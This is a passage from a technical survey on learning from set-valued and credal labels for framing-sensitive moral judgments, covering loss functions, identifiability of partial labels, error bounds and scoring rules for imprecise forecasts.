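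average loss = (1/|S|) Σ L(k, p), summed over the verdicts k in the list S

Suppose the list is {wrong, optional} and the model predicts 0.50 for "wrong", 0.30 for "optional" and 0.20 for "required". Average cross-entropy pushes the prediction towards an even split between the two candidates. Jin and Ghahramani's method divides the target in proportion to the current prediction, which gives "wrong" 0.625 and "optional" 0.375. Optimistic KL selects the same target if the label is the set of all mixtures of the two candidates. Optimistic cross-entropy puts the whole target on "wrong".

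The list {wrong, not wrong} contains no information, but some of these rules still push the model toward a particular prediction. Averaging moves it to 0.50, and optimistic cross-entropy moves it to 0 or 1, depending on which side of 0.50 the model starts. Optimistic KL leaves the prediction unchanged, as does Jin and Ghahramani's method.

Lv and colleagues prove that, contrary to the common view, averaging can recover the true label under mild assumptions if the loss is *bounded*, meaning that it can't exceed some fixed value. They also show that averaging cross-entropy, which is unbounded, may fail. The simplest bounded loss, 1 − pₖ, illustrates why. Its average over {wrong, optional} depends only on the total probability of the two candidates, so the model can divide that total in whatever way fits the other items. Average cross-entropy penalises any uneven division.

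Identification looks for one label that the input determines, whereas averaging can treat the true label as one outcome of a random process, so averaging is better suited to verdicts that vary between people. But it can't represent an item whose status is unsettled. In practice the two approaches overlap, because modern identification methods begin by averaging over the candidate labels and select among them only once the model has learned something.

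### Using other items to narrow a label

Optimistic KL leaves item 1's prediction undetermined between 0.40 and 0.70, and other items can then settle it. This is how disambiguation works in credal learning:

1. The model predicts a distribution for each item.
2. For each item, the program finds the member of the label closest to the prediction.
3. The training algorithm moves the predictions towards those members.
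4. The program repeats the process with the new predictions.

Suppose a second item is so similar to item 1 that the model must give both the same prediction, and that its label is 0.60 to 0.80. The combined loss is zero only from 0.60 to 0.70, so the second item narrows the first one's label. This inference is sound only on the epistemic reading, and only if the two items share one correct probability.

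Optimistic cross-entropy is worse here. When the prediction is above 0.50, the loss uses the upper end of each label, 0.70 and 0.80, as the target, so training moves the prediction to their average, 0.75. That is outside item 1's label, even though some predictions would satisfy both labels.

### Label relaxation

Credal learning adopted the optimistic loss to reduce overconfidence. A dataset usually gives one class per example, and training treats that class as having probability 1, which encourages extreme predictions. The standard remedy, label smoothing, moves a little probability to the other classes. Lienen and Hüllermeier, in *From Label Smoothing to Label Relaxation*, object that the smoothed distribution is still one arbitrary target and probably not the true one. They replace it with the set of all distributions that give the observed class a probability of at least 1 − α.

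If the prediction is in the set, the loss is zero. Otherwise, the program builds a target that gives the observed class probability 1 − α and divides the remaining α among the other classes in proportion to the model's prediction. The loss is then the KL divergence of the prediction from that target.

Suppose the observed verdict is "wrong", α is 0.10, and the model predicts 0.70 for "wrong", 0.20 for "optional" and 0.10 for "required". The target is then 0.90, 0.067 and 0.033, and the loss is 0.116. The loss would be the same however the model divided the remaining 0.30 between "optional" and "required".

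Smoothing and relaxation differ most for confident predictions. With two verdicts and α = 0.10, label smoothing sets a target of 0.95 and penalises a prediction of 0.99, while relaxation gives no penalty anywhere from 0.90 to 1. Lienen and Hüllermeier compare relaxation to a regression loss that ignores errors smaller than a chosen tolerance. Relaxation is still in use, and the benchmark in *probly* (2026) includes it with α fixed at 0.1.

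Label relaxation needs KL divergence as its loss. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) classifies robust training methods by their reference data, their set of allowed distributions and how they treat that set. It describes label relaxation as minimising the expected loss under the most favourable distribution in the set, and states that this recovers the original method exactly. This is incorrect when the loss is cross-entropy. Whenever the observed verdict is also the model's most probable one, the most favourable distribution puts all the probability on that verdict, so the loss is the same as in ordinary training on a single verdict and the relaxation has no effect. An appendix gives the correct formula, which uses KL divergence.

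Hanselle and colleagues also define a pessimistic form of label relaxation. They choose cross-entropy for it because pessimistic KL grows without limit as the model's probability for a verdict that the set allows approaches zero. Cross-entropy does too, so this isn't a good reason to prefer it. The choice still affects what the model learns. For a label of 0.90 to 1, pessimistic cross-entropy trains the model to predict 0.90, and pessimistic KL trains it to predict about 0.963.

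Relaxed labels don't fit most frame-unstable items, because they always allow the observed verdict a probability of 1. For a yes-or-no question, the interval must therefore include 0 or 1, but item 1's interval runs from 0.40 to 0.70. The loss is easy to adapt, since the target is the prediction itself if it falls inside the interval and the nearer endpoint if it doesn't. A prediction of 0.80 then has a target of 0.70 and a loss of 0.028.

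### Labels that the model makes for itself

Lienen and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Credal Self-Supervised Learning*, apply the same loss to images that nobody has labelled. They start from FixMatch, a method in which the model's confident predictions become labels for further training. FixMatch ignores an image until the model's confidence passes a threshold. The credal version uses every image from the beginning, with a wide label if the model is unsure:

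1. The program makes a slightly altered copy of the image, for example by flipping it, and a heavily altered copy.
2. The model predicts a class for the slightly altered copy.
3. The program builds a credal label that gives the predicted class at least 1 − α, where α is larger when the model is less confident.
4. It computes the optimistic KL loss between that label and the model's prediction for the heavily altered copy.
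5. As training continues and confidence grows, the labels shrink.

When a confident model is wrong, the labels shrink around its mistakes. *Conformal Credal Self-Supervised Learning* (Lienen, Demir and Hüllermeier, 2022) therefore sets the label's upper bounds with conformal prediction. These labels can have a different bound for each class, so finding the nearest member takes more work. The paper's algorithm fixes the probabilities of one group of classes at a time, and its worst-case running time grows with the cube of the number of classes. With three verdicts, the running time is negligible.

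*Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation*, a later paper by Lienen and Hüllermeier, uses sets to handle labels that may be wrong. Its method keeps the annotator's label and adds any other class to which the model gives a probability of at least β. Suppose an annotator wrote "wrong", β is 0.50, and the model predicts 0.30 for "wrong", 0.60 for "optional" and 0.10 for "required". The new label limits "required" to a small probability α and allows any split of the rest between "wrong" and "optional". If α is 0.05, the target is about 0.32 for "wrong", 0.63 for "optional" and 0.05 for "required". The model no longer has to reproduce a verdict that conflicts with what it has learned from the rest of the data.

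One could easily apply self-training to moral items by using two frames in place of the two altered images. This would train the model to give the same answer in both frames, which is desirable if the frames distort a right verdict and the model settles on that verdict. But if the label is meant to record that an item is frame-unstable, the method would remove that instability from the model's answers.

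### The argument for the trade-off loss

Campagner recommends the trade-off loss on theoretical grounds. If a label contains the true distribution, the model's true loss lies between the optimistic and the pessimistic loss. Estimating the true loss by the midpoint minimizes the largest possible error.

For item 1 and a prediction of 0.60, the cross-entropy is between 0.632 and 0.754. The trade-off loss of 0.693 can be wrong by at most 0.061, while either end of the range could be wrong by 0.122. This smaller maximum error is a sound reason to use the trade-off loss as an estimate of the cross-entropy.

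Campagner's next claim, that the trade-off loss has the lowest upper bound on the true loss, is less secure. He gets each bound by adding the largest possible error to the loss. By his own definitions, the bound is 0.754 for both the trade-off loss (0.693 + 0.061) and the optimistic loss (0.632 + 0.122). But in his theorem he gives only the average, 0.693, as the trade-off bound, leaving out the added error. The true loss can be as high as 0.754, so no valid upper bound can be lower.

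Once corrected, the argument supports a different choice for training. Someone who wants the lowest guaranteed loss should minimise the upper end of the range, and that is the pessimistic loss. The trade-off loss remains a reasonable way to report how well a finished model fits imprecise labels. Campagner's paper contains no experiments that could favour it on other grounds. (He also proves bounds on how well a model trained on credal labels performs on new data.)

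His analysis of how hard the losses are to compute is more useful. Finding the smallest loss over a convex set is usually manageable, because the program can move step by step towards the nearest member. Finding the largest can be very hard, because the loss may have a separate peak at every corner of the set. The problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The trade-off loss includes the pessimistic one, so it is just as hard to compute.

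The solution is to list the corners and check each one. For the common kinds of credal set that Campagner considers, K verdicts give at most K! corners, which is 6 for three verdicts but more than 3.6 million for ten. When a label is built from frames, every corner is the distribution from one of the frames, so with three frames the program compares only three numbers, however many verdicts there are.

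### A classifier with two heads

All the models so far output a single distribution, so their predictions can't show the width of a label even if training uses it. A prediction of 0.55 for item 1 looks the same as a prediction of 0.55 for the stable item 2. Wang and Chau point out that earlier neural networks that output credal sets were all designed for precise labels. Their pessimistic-optimistic credal classifier is meant to carry the imprecision of the labels through to the predictions.

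The network has a shared body that processes the input and two *heads*, separate final layers that each output a distribution. One head minimises pessimistic cross-entropy and the other optimistic cross-entropy. Training adds the two losses, so both heads influence the shared body. The output is the line segment between the two predicted distributions. Its length in total-variation distance is the uncertainty score, and its midpoint is the prediction when a user needs a single distribution.

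Wang and Chau derive targets for their relaxed labels, which require only that the leading verdict have a probability of at least α. Each target gives α to the leading verdict. The pessimistic head's target gives the remaining 1 − α to the verdict to which that head assigns the lowest probability, and the optimistic head's target gives it to the verdict to which that head assigns the highest. Finding these targets takes one pass through the list of verdicts.

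Item 1 is a yes-or-no question whose relaxed label runs from 0.547 to 1. Once both heads predict more than 0.50, the pessimistic head's target is 0.547, the pooled probability, and the optimistic head's target is 1, the majority verdict. For yes-or-no questions like this one, the classifier is then close to an ordinary model with one head for soft labels and one for hard labels. Ideally it outputs 0.547 to 1 for item 1, which matches the label exactly, and the same for item 2, which has the same relaxed label.

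The training objective also accepts other credal labels, such as the range of the frames' shares. But if that label is 0.40 to 0.70, the pessimistic head should learn 0.50 and the optimistic head 0.70, so the ideal output is 0.50 to 0.70. This interval leaves out frame B's share of 0.40 and is 0.20 wide instead of 0.30. Its midpoint, 0.60, is also well above both the pooled probability and the label's midpoint. If the optimistic head starts below 0.50, it may settle at 0.40, making the output 0.40 to 0.50.

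Karl's interval of 0.32 to 0.68 is symmetrical around 0.50, so its ends have the same entropy and neither is the better target. The output could be 0.32 to 0.50 or 0.50 to 0.68, depending on where training starts.

This problem affects every interval with 0.50 strictly inside it and no others. For an interval such as 0.60 to 0.90, the two heads learn the two ends and the output matches the label. The affected intervals belong to items whose majority verdict reverses between frames, and these are the items for which recording the instability matters most.

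With three or more verdicts, a segment can't reproduce most credal labels. For item 1's triangular label, the ideal output runs from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.46, 0.32, 0.22), and its width is 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the label. This doesn't contradict Wang and Chau, who don't claim that the output will match or contain the label. But it means that the segment isn't an estimate of how far framing moves a verdict.

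### Predicting the bounds themselves

If the aim is to predict a range, a model can output its two ends. The network computes two raw scores, a and b, and converts them with the sigmoid function σ, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

lower = σ(a), upper = lower + (1 − lower) σ(b)

This guarantees that the lower bound never exceeds the upper one. Training then compares each output with the matching end of the label. For item 1, the loss is

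H(0.40, lower) + H(0.70, upper)

and it is smallest when the model outputs 0.40 and 0.70. The label has in effect become two point labels, each with an ordinary loss. This corresponds to Hüllermeier's advice for ontic data, which is to reproduce the sets. It also suits an annotator who simply wants to predict how far the shares will move, whatever the explanation.

The loss has to penalise the model both for leaving out part of the label and for going beyond it. With only the first penalty, the model could avoid any loss by outputting 0 to 1 for every item. With only the second, it could do so by outputting a single point inside each label.

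A model trained on bounds learns how the annotator built them as well as how people judge. If the labels came from ten frames, it will predict wider ranges than if they came from three. If the bounds are 95% limits, its predicted ranges will also reflect the size of the original samples, which is irrelevant to a new item.

A model can also have one head per frame instead of predicting bounds. This requires every item to have the same kinds of frame, such as first person, third person and reversed order. For item 1, the heads' targets would be 0.70, 0.40 and 0.54, and each head would be trained with ordinary cross-entropy. The lowest and highest outputs are the ends of the predicted interval. With three verdicts, the convex hull of the heads' distributions is a predicted credal set, and it can match a triangular label exactly. The model also gives a separate answer for each frame, so a user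 who knows the mix of frames can calculate a single probability.

If the frames differ from item to item, the bounds can be trained as quantiles. For a low quantile such as the 5th percentile, the loss on each frame's share q is

0.05 (q − lower) if q is above the lower bound

0.95 (lower − q) if q is below it

The loss penalizes an output that is too high 19 times as heavily as one that is too low by the same amount, which keeps the output near the bottom of the shares. Swapping the two weights gives the upper bound. For item 1 alone, the bounds are again 0.40 and 0.70. Over many items, the model learns how widely shares vary for items of that kind, although part of that variation will be sampling error.

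### Which loss for which purpose

The reason for using a set should determine the loss. Hanselle and colleagues suggest an optimistic loss when the uncertainty comes from flaws in the data that training might correct, and a pessimistic one when it concerns the conditions in which people will use the model. The optimistic loss therefore suits an unknown correct probability, and the pessimistic loss suits an unknown mix of frames. Neither suits predicting the range itself.

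The table omits optimistic cross-entropy because that loss favours the most one-sided frame for reasons unrelated to the judgments. It also omits trade-off cross-entropy because, for two verdicts, training on the midpoint gives the same result with less work.

| Purpose | What to train with | Prediction for 0.40 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Find one correct probability with the help of similar items | Optimistic KL | A value in the interval, which other items determine |
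| Limit the total loss under any mix of the frames | Pessimistic cross-entropy | 0.50 |
| Limit the extra loss from not knowing the mix | Pessimistic KL | 0.552 |
| Give one compromise probability | Ordinary cross-entropy on the midpoint or the pooled probability | 0.55 or 0.547 |
| Predict how far the verdict moves between frames | Ordinary cross-entropy on each bound, or one head per frame | 0.40 to 0.70 |
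| Mark an item that has no settled answer | Ordinary cross-entropy with an "indeterminate" class | "Indeterminate", if there is separate evidence for it |

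## What set-valued labels cannot reveal

A trained model gives a prediction for every item, even when the labels fit several predictions equally well. More data would sometimes settle which prediction is right, but in some cases no amount would be enough. A quantity is *identifiable* if the exact distribution of the observed data would determine its value. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity *partially identified* if that distribution is compatible with several values.

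For item 1, the share of people who say "wrong" in frame A is identifiable, because asking more randomly chosen people makes the estimate more accurate. We can't identify the share among a model's future users from the same judgments, because they contain no information about which frames those users will see.

### Verdicts that always appear together

The theory is most complete for superset labels. Cour, Sapp and Taskar (2011), in *Learning from Partial Labels*, define the *ambiguity degree* as the highest probability that one particular wrong label accompanies the true one:

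γ = max Pr(z is in the list | input x, true label y)

The maximum covers every input, its true label and every wrong label z. If γ is 0, each list contains only the true label. If γ is 1, some input has a wrong label that always appears with the true one, so the lists for that input can't show which of the two is true.

Cour and colleagues tried their method on the television series *Lost*. A screenplay shows who is in a scene but not which face belongs to whom, so every face gets the names of all the characters in the scene. Most characters appear with different people in different scenes, which was enough to name faces with 6% error among 8 characters and 13% among 32.

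Liu and Dietterich (2014), in *Learnability of the Superset Label Learning Problem*, prove that a degree γ below 1 is sufficient if at least one of the models under consideration classifies everything correctly. A wrong prediction then falls outside the list with probability at least 1 − γ, so enough examples will expose every bad model. The number of examples in their formula is roughly proportional to 1/log(2/(1 + γ)). This is 2.4 times as many as for ordinary labels when γ is 0.5, about 14 times as many at 0.9 and 138 times as many at 0.99.

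In posts like those on the Reddit forum, a verdict can blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Suppose that an annotator lists every verdict that wins in at least one frame, that 600 of 1,000 posts get the list {no one, other party}, and that neither verdict ever appears without the other. If one model answers "no one" for all 600 posts and another answers "other party", both always choose a listed verdict. They therefore fit the labels equally well, though one of them could be wrong about all 600, and more posts with the same pattern wouldn't show which.

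Katz-Samuels and Scott (2018) give the general argument in *A Mutual Contamination Analysis of Mixed Membership and Partial Label Models*. If two labels appear in exactly the same lists, swapping them throughout a solution gives another solution that fits just as well. The lists in this example still identify the broader verdict "narrator not at fault", which both verdicts imply, so an annotator can merge the two into it without losing any information that the labels contained.

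### When the pattern of the lists is known

A degree of 1 doesn't always prevent learning. Suppose that in another 1,000 posts the right verdict is always "no one" or "other party". When "other party" is right, the list always contains both verdicts, so the degree is still 1. When "no one" is right, 40% of the lists contain only "no one" and the rest contain both. If 240 posts have the list {no one}, they must be about 40% of the posts where no one is to blame, so there are about 600 such posts and about 400 where the other party is to blame.

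Yoshida, Takenouchi and Sugiyama (2021), in *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification*, state the general condition. A *transition matrix* T holds the probability of each list given each true label. If p is the distribution of true labels, the distribution of lists is Tp. Someone who knows T can work back from the lists to p if there is a matrix R that undoes T:

R(Tp) = p

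In the example, this calculation requires the 40% figure. Without it, 240 lists of {no one} are consistent with any number of "no one" posts from 240 to 1,000. *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals* (2020) says that assuming a known transition matrix would often be too strong for superset labels. Yoshida and colleagues also assume that the matrix is the same for every input, which here means the 40% doesn't depend on the post. To estimate the 40%, a researcher would need posts whose right verdict is already known.

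T can also lack such an R when the degree is well below 1. In the next table, adapted from an example by Yoshida and colleagues, the degree is 0.5. Each row gives the probabilities of four lists for one true verdict.

| True verdict | {narrator, everyone} | {narrator, no one} | {other party, everyone} | {other party, no one} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrator | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Other party | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
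| Everyone | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| No one | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

If every post has one right verdict, this pattern is not a problem. Posts of a kind that gets both {narrator, everyone} and {narrator, no one} must be posts where the narrator is to blame. But if people disagree about the verdict on a post, the lists may not show how they are split. Each of the four lists appears a quarter of the time whether half of people blame the narrator and half the other party, or half blame everyone and half blame no one. Yoshida and colleagues prove that this problem can arise only with at least four verdicts. With two or three, a degree below 1 guarantees that R exists.

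The ambiguity degree is therefore a good guide only where each input has one definite label. *Progressive Identification of True Labels for Partial-Label Learning* (Lv, Xu and colleagues, 2020) explicitly limits its proof that training finds the best classifier to this "deterministic" case. *Learning with Proper Partial Labels* (Wu, Lv and Sugiyama, 2021) drops the assumption and instead requires that, for a given input, a list of candidate labels be equally probable whichever of its members is true.

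The table satisfies that condition, because every list that can occur has probability 0.5. But Wu and colleagues' formula for the loss contains the true probabilities of the verdicts, and their program replaces these with the model's own predictions. In this example, a model that predicts an even split between the narrator and the other party gets that split back as its next target, and so does a model that predicts an even split between everyone and no one. Proving the formula correct therefore doesn't show that the program will find the right distribution.

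### Why frame-unstable items break the usual assumptions

A character in *Lost* appears in many scenes with different people, whereas a moral item usually has only one list of candidate verdicts. If an annotator builds that list from a fixed set of frames with plenty of judges, repeating the work will produce the same list. Cour and colleagues define the ambiguity degree input by input, so one such item with two candidates is enough to make it 1. With few judges, the list varies, but only by chance, and it may omit the true verdict.

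A learner can find out about such an item only from other items. Liu and Dietterich describe a problem that is learnable in this way even though one wrong label always accompanies the true one. It is learnable because none of the models under consideration ever confuses the two labels. They concede that their example isn't very realistic. A large neural network can represent nearly any assignment of verdicts to items, so it rules out few confusions in advance.

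The wrong candidates also depend on the item's content. Qiao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Reduction-based Pseudo-label Generation for Instance-dependent Partial Label Learning*, study lists whose wrong labels are related to features of the input. They argue that a model tends to overfit those labels and then reinforces the mistake by using its own predictions to clean up the lists. Framing could easily cause the same problem, because a narrator who wants sympathy supplies reasons for blaming somebody else, and a model learns from the text that contains those reasons.

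Their remedy is to train extra branches of the network, each ignoring certain labels, and combine them using weights learned from a validation set whose correct labels must be known. A moral version would need a collection of hard items with agreed verdicts, and nobody has one.

More basically, the list may not contain exactly one true verdict. Readers cannot tell from the list {wrong, optional} whether one of the two verdicts is right, the item has no right verdict, or every frame misleads the majority.

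### How training invents a verdict

Suppose a model can't distinguish between 100 similar acts, so it must give them all the same prediction. Of these, 10 have the list {wrong}, 2 have {optional} and 88 have {wrong, optional}. The model has learned to give "required" no probability because it is never a candidate. The final probability of "wrong" then depends on how the loss treats the 88 lists.

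| Treatment of the 88 lists | Final probability of "wrong" |
|---|---|
| Average cross-entropy over the candidates | 0.54 |
| Optimistic KL | 0.83 |
| Optimistic cross-entropy, from a start above 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Optimistic cross-entropy, from a start below 0.50 | 0.10 |

The 88 lists contain no information about which of the two verdicts is right. Under optimistic KL they add nothing to the loss, so the 12 clear acts determine the prediction of 10/12. Optimistic cross-entropy counts each of the 88 as a vote for whichever verdict is already ahead, so "wrong" ends up with either 98 votes or 10.

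Lv, Xu and colleagues warn that using only the smallest loss among the listed candidates can lock training onto a wrong early choice. They instead give every candidate equal weight at first, then reset the weights in proportion to the model's predictions. If the model fitted the new weights fully in each round, its probability of "wrong" here would rise without any new judgments, from 0.54 after the first round to 0.58 after the second and 0.61 after the third, and would keep rising towards 0.83.

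A prediction of 0.83 is sensible if each of the 88 acts has a correct verdict and that verdict is "wrong" as often as it is among the 12 clear acts. If the 88 acts have no correct verdict, the prediction implies one that doesn't exist. Readers can't tell this from the output, because a model could also output 0.83 for an act that 83% of judges called wrong.

Retraining with a different *random seed* can expose some invented verdicts. The seed fixes the starting values of a model's parameters and the order of its training examples, so optimistic cross-entropy can lead to 0.98 in some runs and 0.10 in others. *Neuro-symbolic Weak Supervision* (2025) describes a task in which a model can fit every indirect label and still classify every example wrongly, and links this to training results that fall into two groups depending on the seed.

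Detecting such a split takes more than a couple of runs. If half of all starts lead to each answer, five runs will all agree about 6% of the time. If only one start in ten leads to the rarer answer, ten runs will all give the more common answer 35% of the time.

Agreement between seeds is weaker evidence than disagreement, because optimistic KL in the example leads to 0.83 from every start, whether or not the verdict is invented. When seeds agree, changing the kind of model may help. A model that groups acts by who gets hurt will compare the 88 with different clear acts than a model that groups them by vocabulary, and the two may reach different verdicts. A researcher can also remove the 12 clear acts and retrain. The prediction would then stay wherever it started, which would show that the 0.83 had come entirely from those 12.

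A more direct check is to label one doubtful item "wrong" and retrain the model, then label it "optional" and retrain again. If the two models fit all the other labels equally well, the data don't determine the verdict. Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute, so this check makes sense only for a sample of items.

Researchers often test a method by adding wrong labels at random to a dataset with known answers and checking whether the method removes them. Cour and colleagues note that several earlier papers reported results only on such artificial lists of labels. Success on these lists isn't much evidence about lists that come from framing, because the chance that a random label is added doesn't depend on the right answer.

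### Which conclusions the lists still support

The economist Charles Manski begins with the conclusions that hold without any assumption about the missing information. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains that an observed outcome is treated as a set with one member, and a missing outcome as the set of all its possible values. In the example, if every act has a right verdict and that verdict is on the act's list, between 10 and 98 of the 100 acts are wrong. This range is almost useless, a common complaint about the method. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Cochran used bounds of this kind for surveys with missing data in 1953 but gave them up because they were so often very conservative.

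Bounding each verdict separately can allow combinations that the data rule out. Suppose that half of the posts on a forum have the list {narrator, other party} and the other half have {everyone, no one}. Each verdict applies to between 0% and 50% of the posts. Taken separately, these ranges permit 50% for the narrator and 50% for the other party, although half of the lists include neither. In Manski's approach, the set of distributions that fit all the evidence is the *sharp identification region*, and a larger set that contains it, such as the one these separate ranges allow, is an *outer region*.

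Getting a narrower range takes an assumption, and the usual one is *coarsening at random*. Jaeger (2005), in *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference*, distinguishes between the fact that the truth is in a set and the fact that somebody observed that set. The second fact can carry extra information. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a host who knows where the prize is opens a losing door, and players go wrong if they treat his choice as showing only that the prize is elsewhere. The extra information vanishes if

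Pr(list U | true label y) is the same for every y in U

Wu and colleagues require the same condition for each input. For the 100 acts, it means that framing makes the labels of wrong acts and optional acts ambiguous equally often. About 12% of each kind would then get a clear label (10 of 83 and 2 of 17), so 83 acts would be wrong, as optimistic KL predicts.

But the same lists fit a different account. Suppose that 40 of the acts are wrong and 60 are optional, and that an unflattering description easily makes an optional act look wrong. The frames blur 30 of the wrong acts and 58 of the optional ones. This still gives 10 lists with only "wrong", 2 with only "optional" and 88 with both. Only 34% of the blurred acts are wrong, but the model still predicts 83%.

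In practice, it seems likely that some verdicts are blurred into several candidates more often than others. In the Reddit study, verdicts that blamed no one flipped about six times as often as verdicts that blamed the other party. If the original verdicts were mostly right, a list with several candidates is evidence that no one is to blame.

Jaeger also concludes that the most natural procedures for producing data that are coarsened at random meet a stronger condition, *coarsening completely at random*. A survey would meet it by tossing a coin to decide whether a respondent's form has separate boxes for "wrong" and "optional" or one box for both, since the coin has no connection with the right verdict. Framing doesn't work like the coin, because the effect of a frame depends on the act. *An Algorithmic and a geometric characterization of coarsening at random* (2008) adds that a small change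 in the probabilities can mean the data are no longer coarsened at random.

An assumption weaker than even blurring can still narrow the range. For example, an annotator might assume that wrong acts come through clearly between one and three times as often as optional ones. The number of wrong acts is then between 63 and 83, compared with between 10 and 98 under no assumption. Anyone who doubts the assumption can change the "three" and recalculate.

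### Two error bounds for credal labels

Credal labels raise the same problem in a different form. Campagner proves that the expected gap between a model's true loss and the loss measured on credal labels is at most

2R + L(η + α)

R measures how flexible the model class is relative to the amount of data, and it usually shrinks as the data grow. L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the target or the prediction. The terms for label quality are α, the average width of the labels, and η, the average distance from the true distribution to the nearest member of the label.

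Wang and Chau bound something slightly different, the extra loss of their classifier's averaged prediction compared with the best ordinary model of the same design. With probability 1 − δ, it is at most

4R + 2B√(log(2/δ) / 2n) + optimisation error + L × average width

Here n is the number of items, B is the largest possible loss, and L is the most that one prediction's loss can differ between two verdicts. R again measures flexibility.

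Suppose all predictions stay between 0.05 and 0.95, so B is 3.00 and L is 2.94. Suppose also that half of the items in the dataset have a width of 0.30, like item 1, and half have a width of 0.02, like item 2. At 95% confidence, the square-root term is 0.081 for 10,000 items and 0.008 for a million, while the width term is 0.47 for both.

Adding items doesn't reduce the width term, because each new item's label is as wide as the others. Adding judges per frame reduces only the part of the width that allows for small samples.

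A term that doesn't shrink limits the guarantee, but the actual error may be far smaller. For item 1 alone, the width term is 0.88, more than the loss of 0.693 from always predicting 0.50. Ideally, Wang and Chau's classifier would give item 1 an averaged prediction of 0.60. If the true share were 0.40, the extra loss would be only 0.081.

The gap between guarantee and result is even larger for superset labels. A list of two verdicts, treated as a credal label, has the maximum width of 1, yet Liu and Dietterich prove that the error can fall towards zero under their conditions. But Campagner points out that an adversary could construct problems that come close to his bound, so the role of width isn't just a weakness of the proofs.

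Campagner's bound still applies when a label misses the true distribution, but Wang and Chau's theorem does not. Suppose that item 1's users meet only a fourth frame, in which 80% of people say "wrong". The label 0.40 to 0.70 misses that share by 0.10. This violates the theorem's requirement that labels contain the true distribution, whereas in Campagner's bound the item's 0.10 is included in the average η.

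Extending item 1's label to 0.80 would remove that error but add the same amount to the width, so the sum of error and width wouldn't change. But if an annotator extended every label by 0.10 when only one item in ten needed it, η would fall by 0.01 and α would rise by 0.10. Campagner's bound therefore doesn't support widening labels as a general precaution. For future work, Wang and Chau instead suggest treating the labels as random sets that contain the truth with some probability.

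### One interval with several possible causes

A label does not show why the share is uncertain, even if it certainly contains the true share. The interval 0.40 to 0.70 could come from framing, if 70% of people say "wrong" in one frame and 40% in another. It could come from a small sample, if 23 of 42 people say "wrong" in a single frame, which gives 95% limits of about 0.40 and 0.70. Or it could come from lasting disagreement between two countries, if 70% of people in one and 40% in the other say "wrong" whatever the frame.

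A learner that receives only the bounds can't recover the cause. Comparing several trained models doesn't help because, as Wang and Chau note, the comparison shows how much the models vary but doesn't by itself recover information missing from the targets.

The simplest way to check whether an interval is wide because of a small sample is to ask more people. With ten times as many judges, the interval from the single frame would shrink to about 0.50 to 0.60, while the other two would not change. A researcher needs all four rows of the next table to tell those two apart.

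| Share who say "wrong" | Framing only | Country only | Both equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1, frame A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Country 1, frame B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Country 2, frame A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Country 2, frame B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The top and bottom rows alone wouldn't help, because they are the same in all three columns.

Letting people choose what they read causes a similar problem within one country. Suppose half choose frame A and 70% of them say "wrong", while the other half choose frame B and 40% of them say "wrong". Nobody knows how either half would have answered the other version. If everyone had read frame A, the share saying "wrong" could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.85, and if everyone had read frame B, anywhere from 0.20 to 0.70. The effect of reading A instead of B is therefore between −0.35 and 0.65. For a yes-or-no verdict, a range calculated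 this way always includes zero. If the frames had been assigned at random, the same answers would give a single estimate of 0.30, plus or minus sampling error.

Lasting disagreement between people can also look like indecision within each person. If 55% of people say "wrong" in every frame, everyone may have a firm view, or everyone may be wavering, with a 55% chance of saying "wrong" each time. Asking the same people again in the same frame would distinguish these cases, because people with firm views would repeat their answers, while about half of those wavering would change theirs.

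A single study can collect all of this by assigning frames at random within each group of judges and bringing some judges back for a second session with the same frame. The dataset would then need to store the counts separately for each group, along with the number of judges who changed their answer between sessions.

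## Scoring set-valued predictions and reading the experiments

A useful score for set-valued predictions has to weigh width against error, because a prediction of 0 to 1 can never be wrong about a moral item, while a prediction of 0.54 to 0.56 looks precise even if most judgments fall outside it. Good scores for single probabilities have existed since the 1950s, but several theorems show that no score for sets can have all of their desirable properties.

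### Scores for one probability

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, here a penalty, so lower is better. The rule is *strictly proper* if a forecaster who believes p expects the lowest penalty from reporting p and a higher one from reporting anything else. The Brier penalty is (o − q)², where q is the forecast probability of an event and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is p, the expected penalty is

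p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and it is smallest at q = p. Take item 1, the invented act that 70% of people call wrong in frame A, 40% in frame B and 54% in frame C. The event is that a new judge in frame A says "wrong". A forecast of 0.70 has an expected penalty of 0.21, a forecast of 0.55 has 0.2325, and a forecast of 1 has 0.30.

Cross-entropy against the judge's answer is also strictly proper, but the absolute error |o − q| isn't. When the true probability is 0.70, the expected absolute error is 0.42 for a forecast of 0.70 but only 0.30 for a forecast of 1, so it rewards exaggeration.

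### Why no score does the same for sets

One obvious way to score an interval is to average the Brier penalties at its two ends. For a report of 0.40 to 0.70, the average penalty is 0.225 if the new judge says "wrong" and 0.325 otherwise. A report of 0.55 gets a lower penalty in both cases, 0.2025 and 0.3025, so this score discourages intervals altogether.

The tester could reduce the penalty for anyone who reports an interval. A reduction of 0.0225 only gives the interval the same penalty as 0.55. A reduction of 0.03 gives it a lower penalty than 0.55 whatever the judge says, so someone who believes 0.55 does better by reporting the interval.

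Changing the formula for the interval's penalty doesn't help. Let x be the interval's penalty if the judge says "wrong" and y its penalty otherwise. If √x + √y is at least 1, the single probability 1 − √x does at least as well as the interval in both cases. If √x + √y is less than 1, some single probability does worse than the interval in both cases, so people who believe that probability have no reason to report it.

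Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2012) proved a general version of this dilemma. As Singh and colleagues summarise, a score for imprecise forecasts must either weaken the incentive to be honest or let more precise forecasts dominate some imprecise ones. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2015) added that the compromise can reward false precision. Schoenfield (2017) showed that any continuous rule either is trivial or fails at calibration in natural decision problems.

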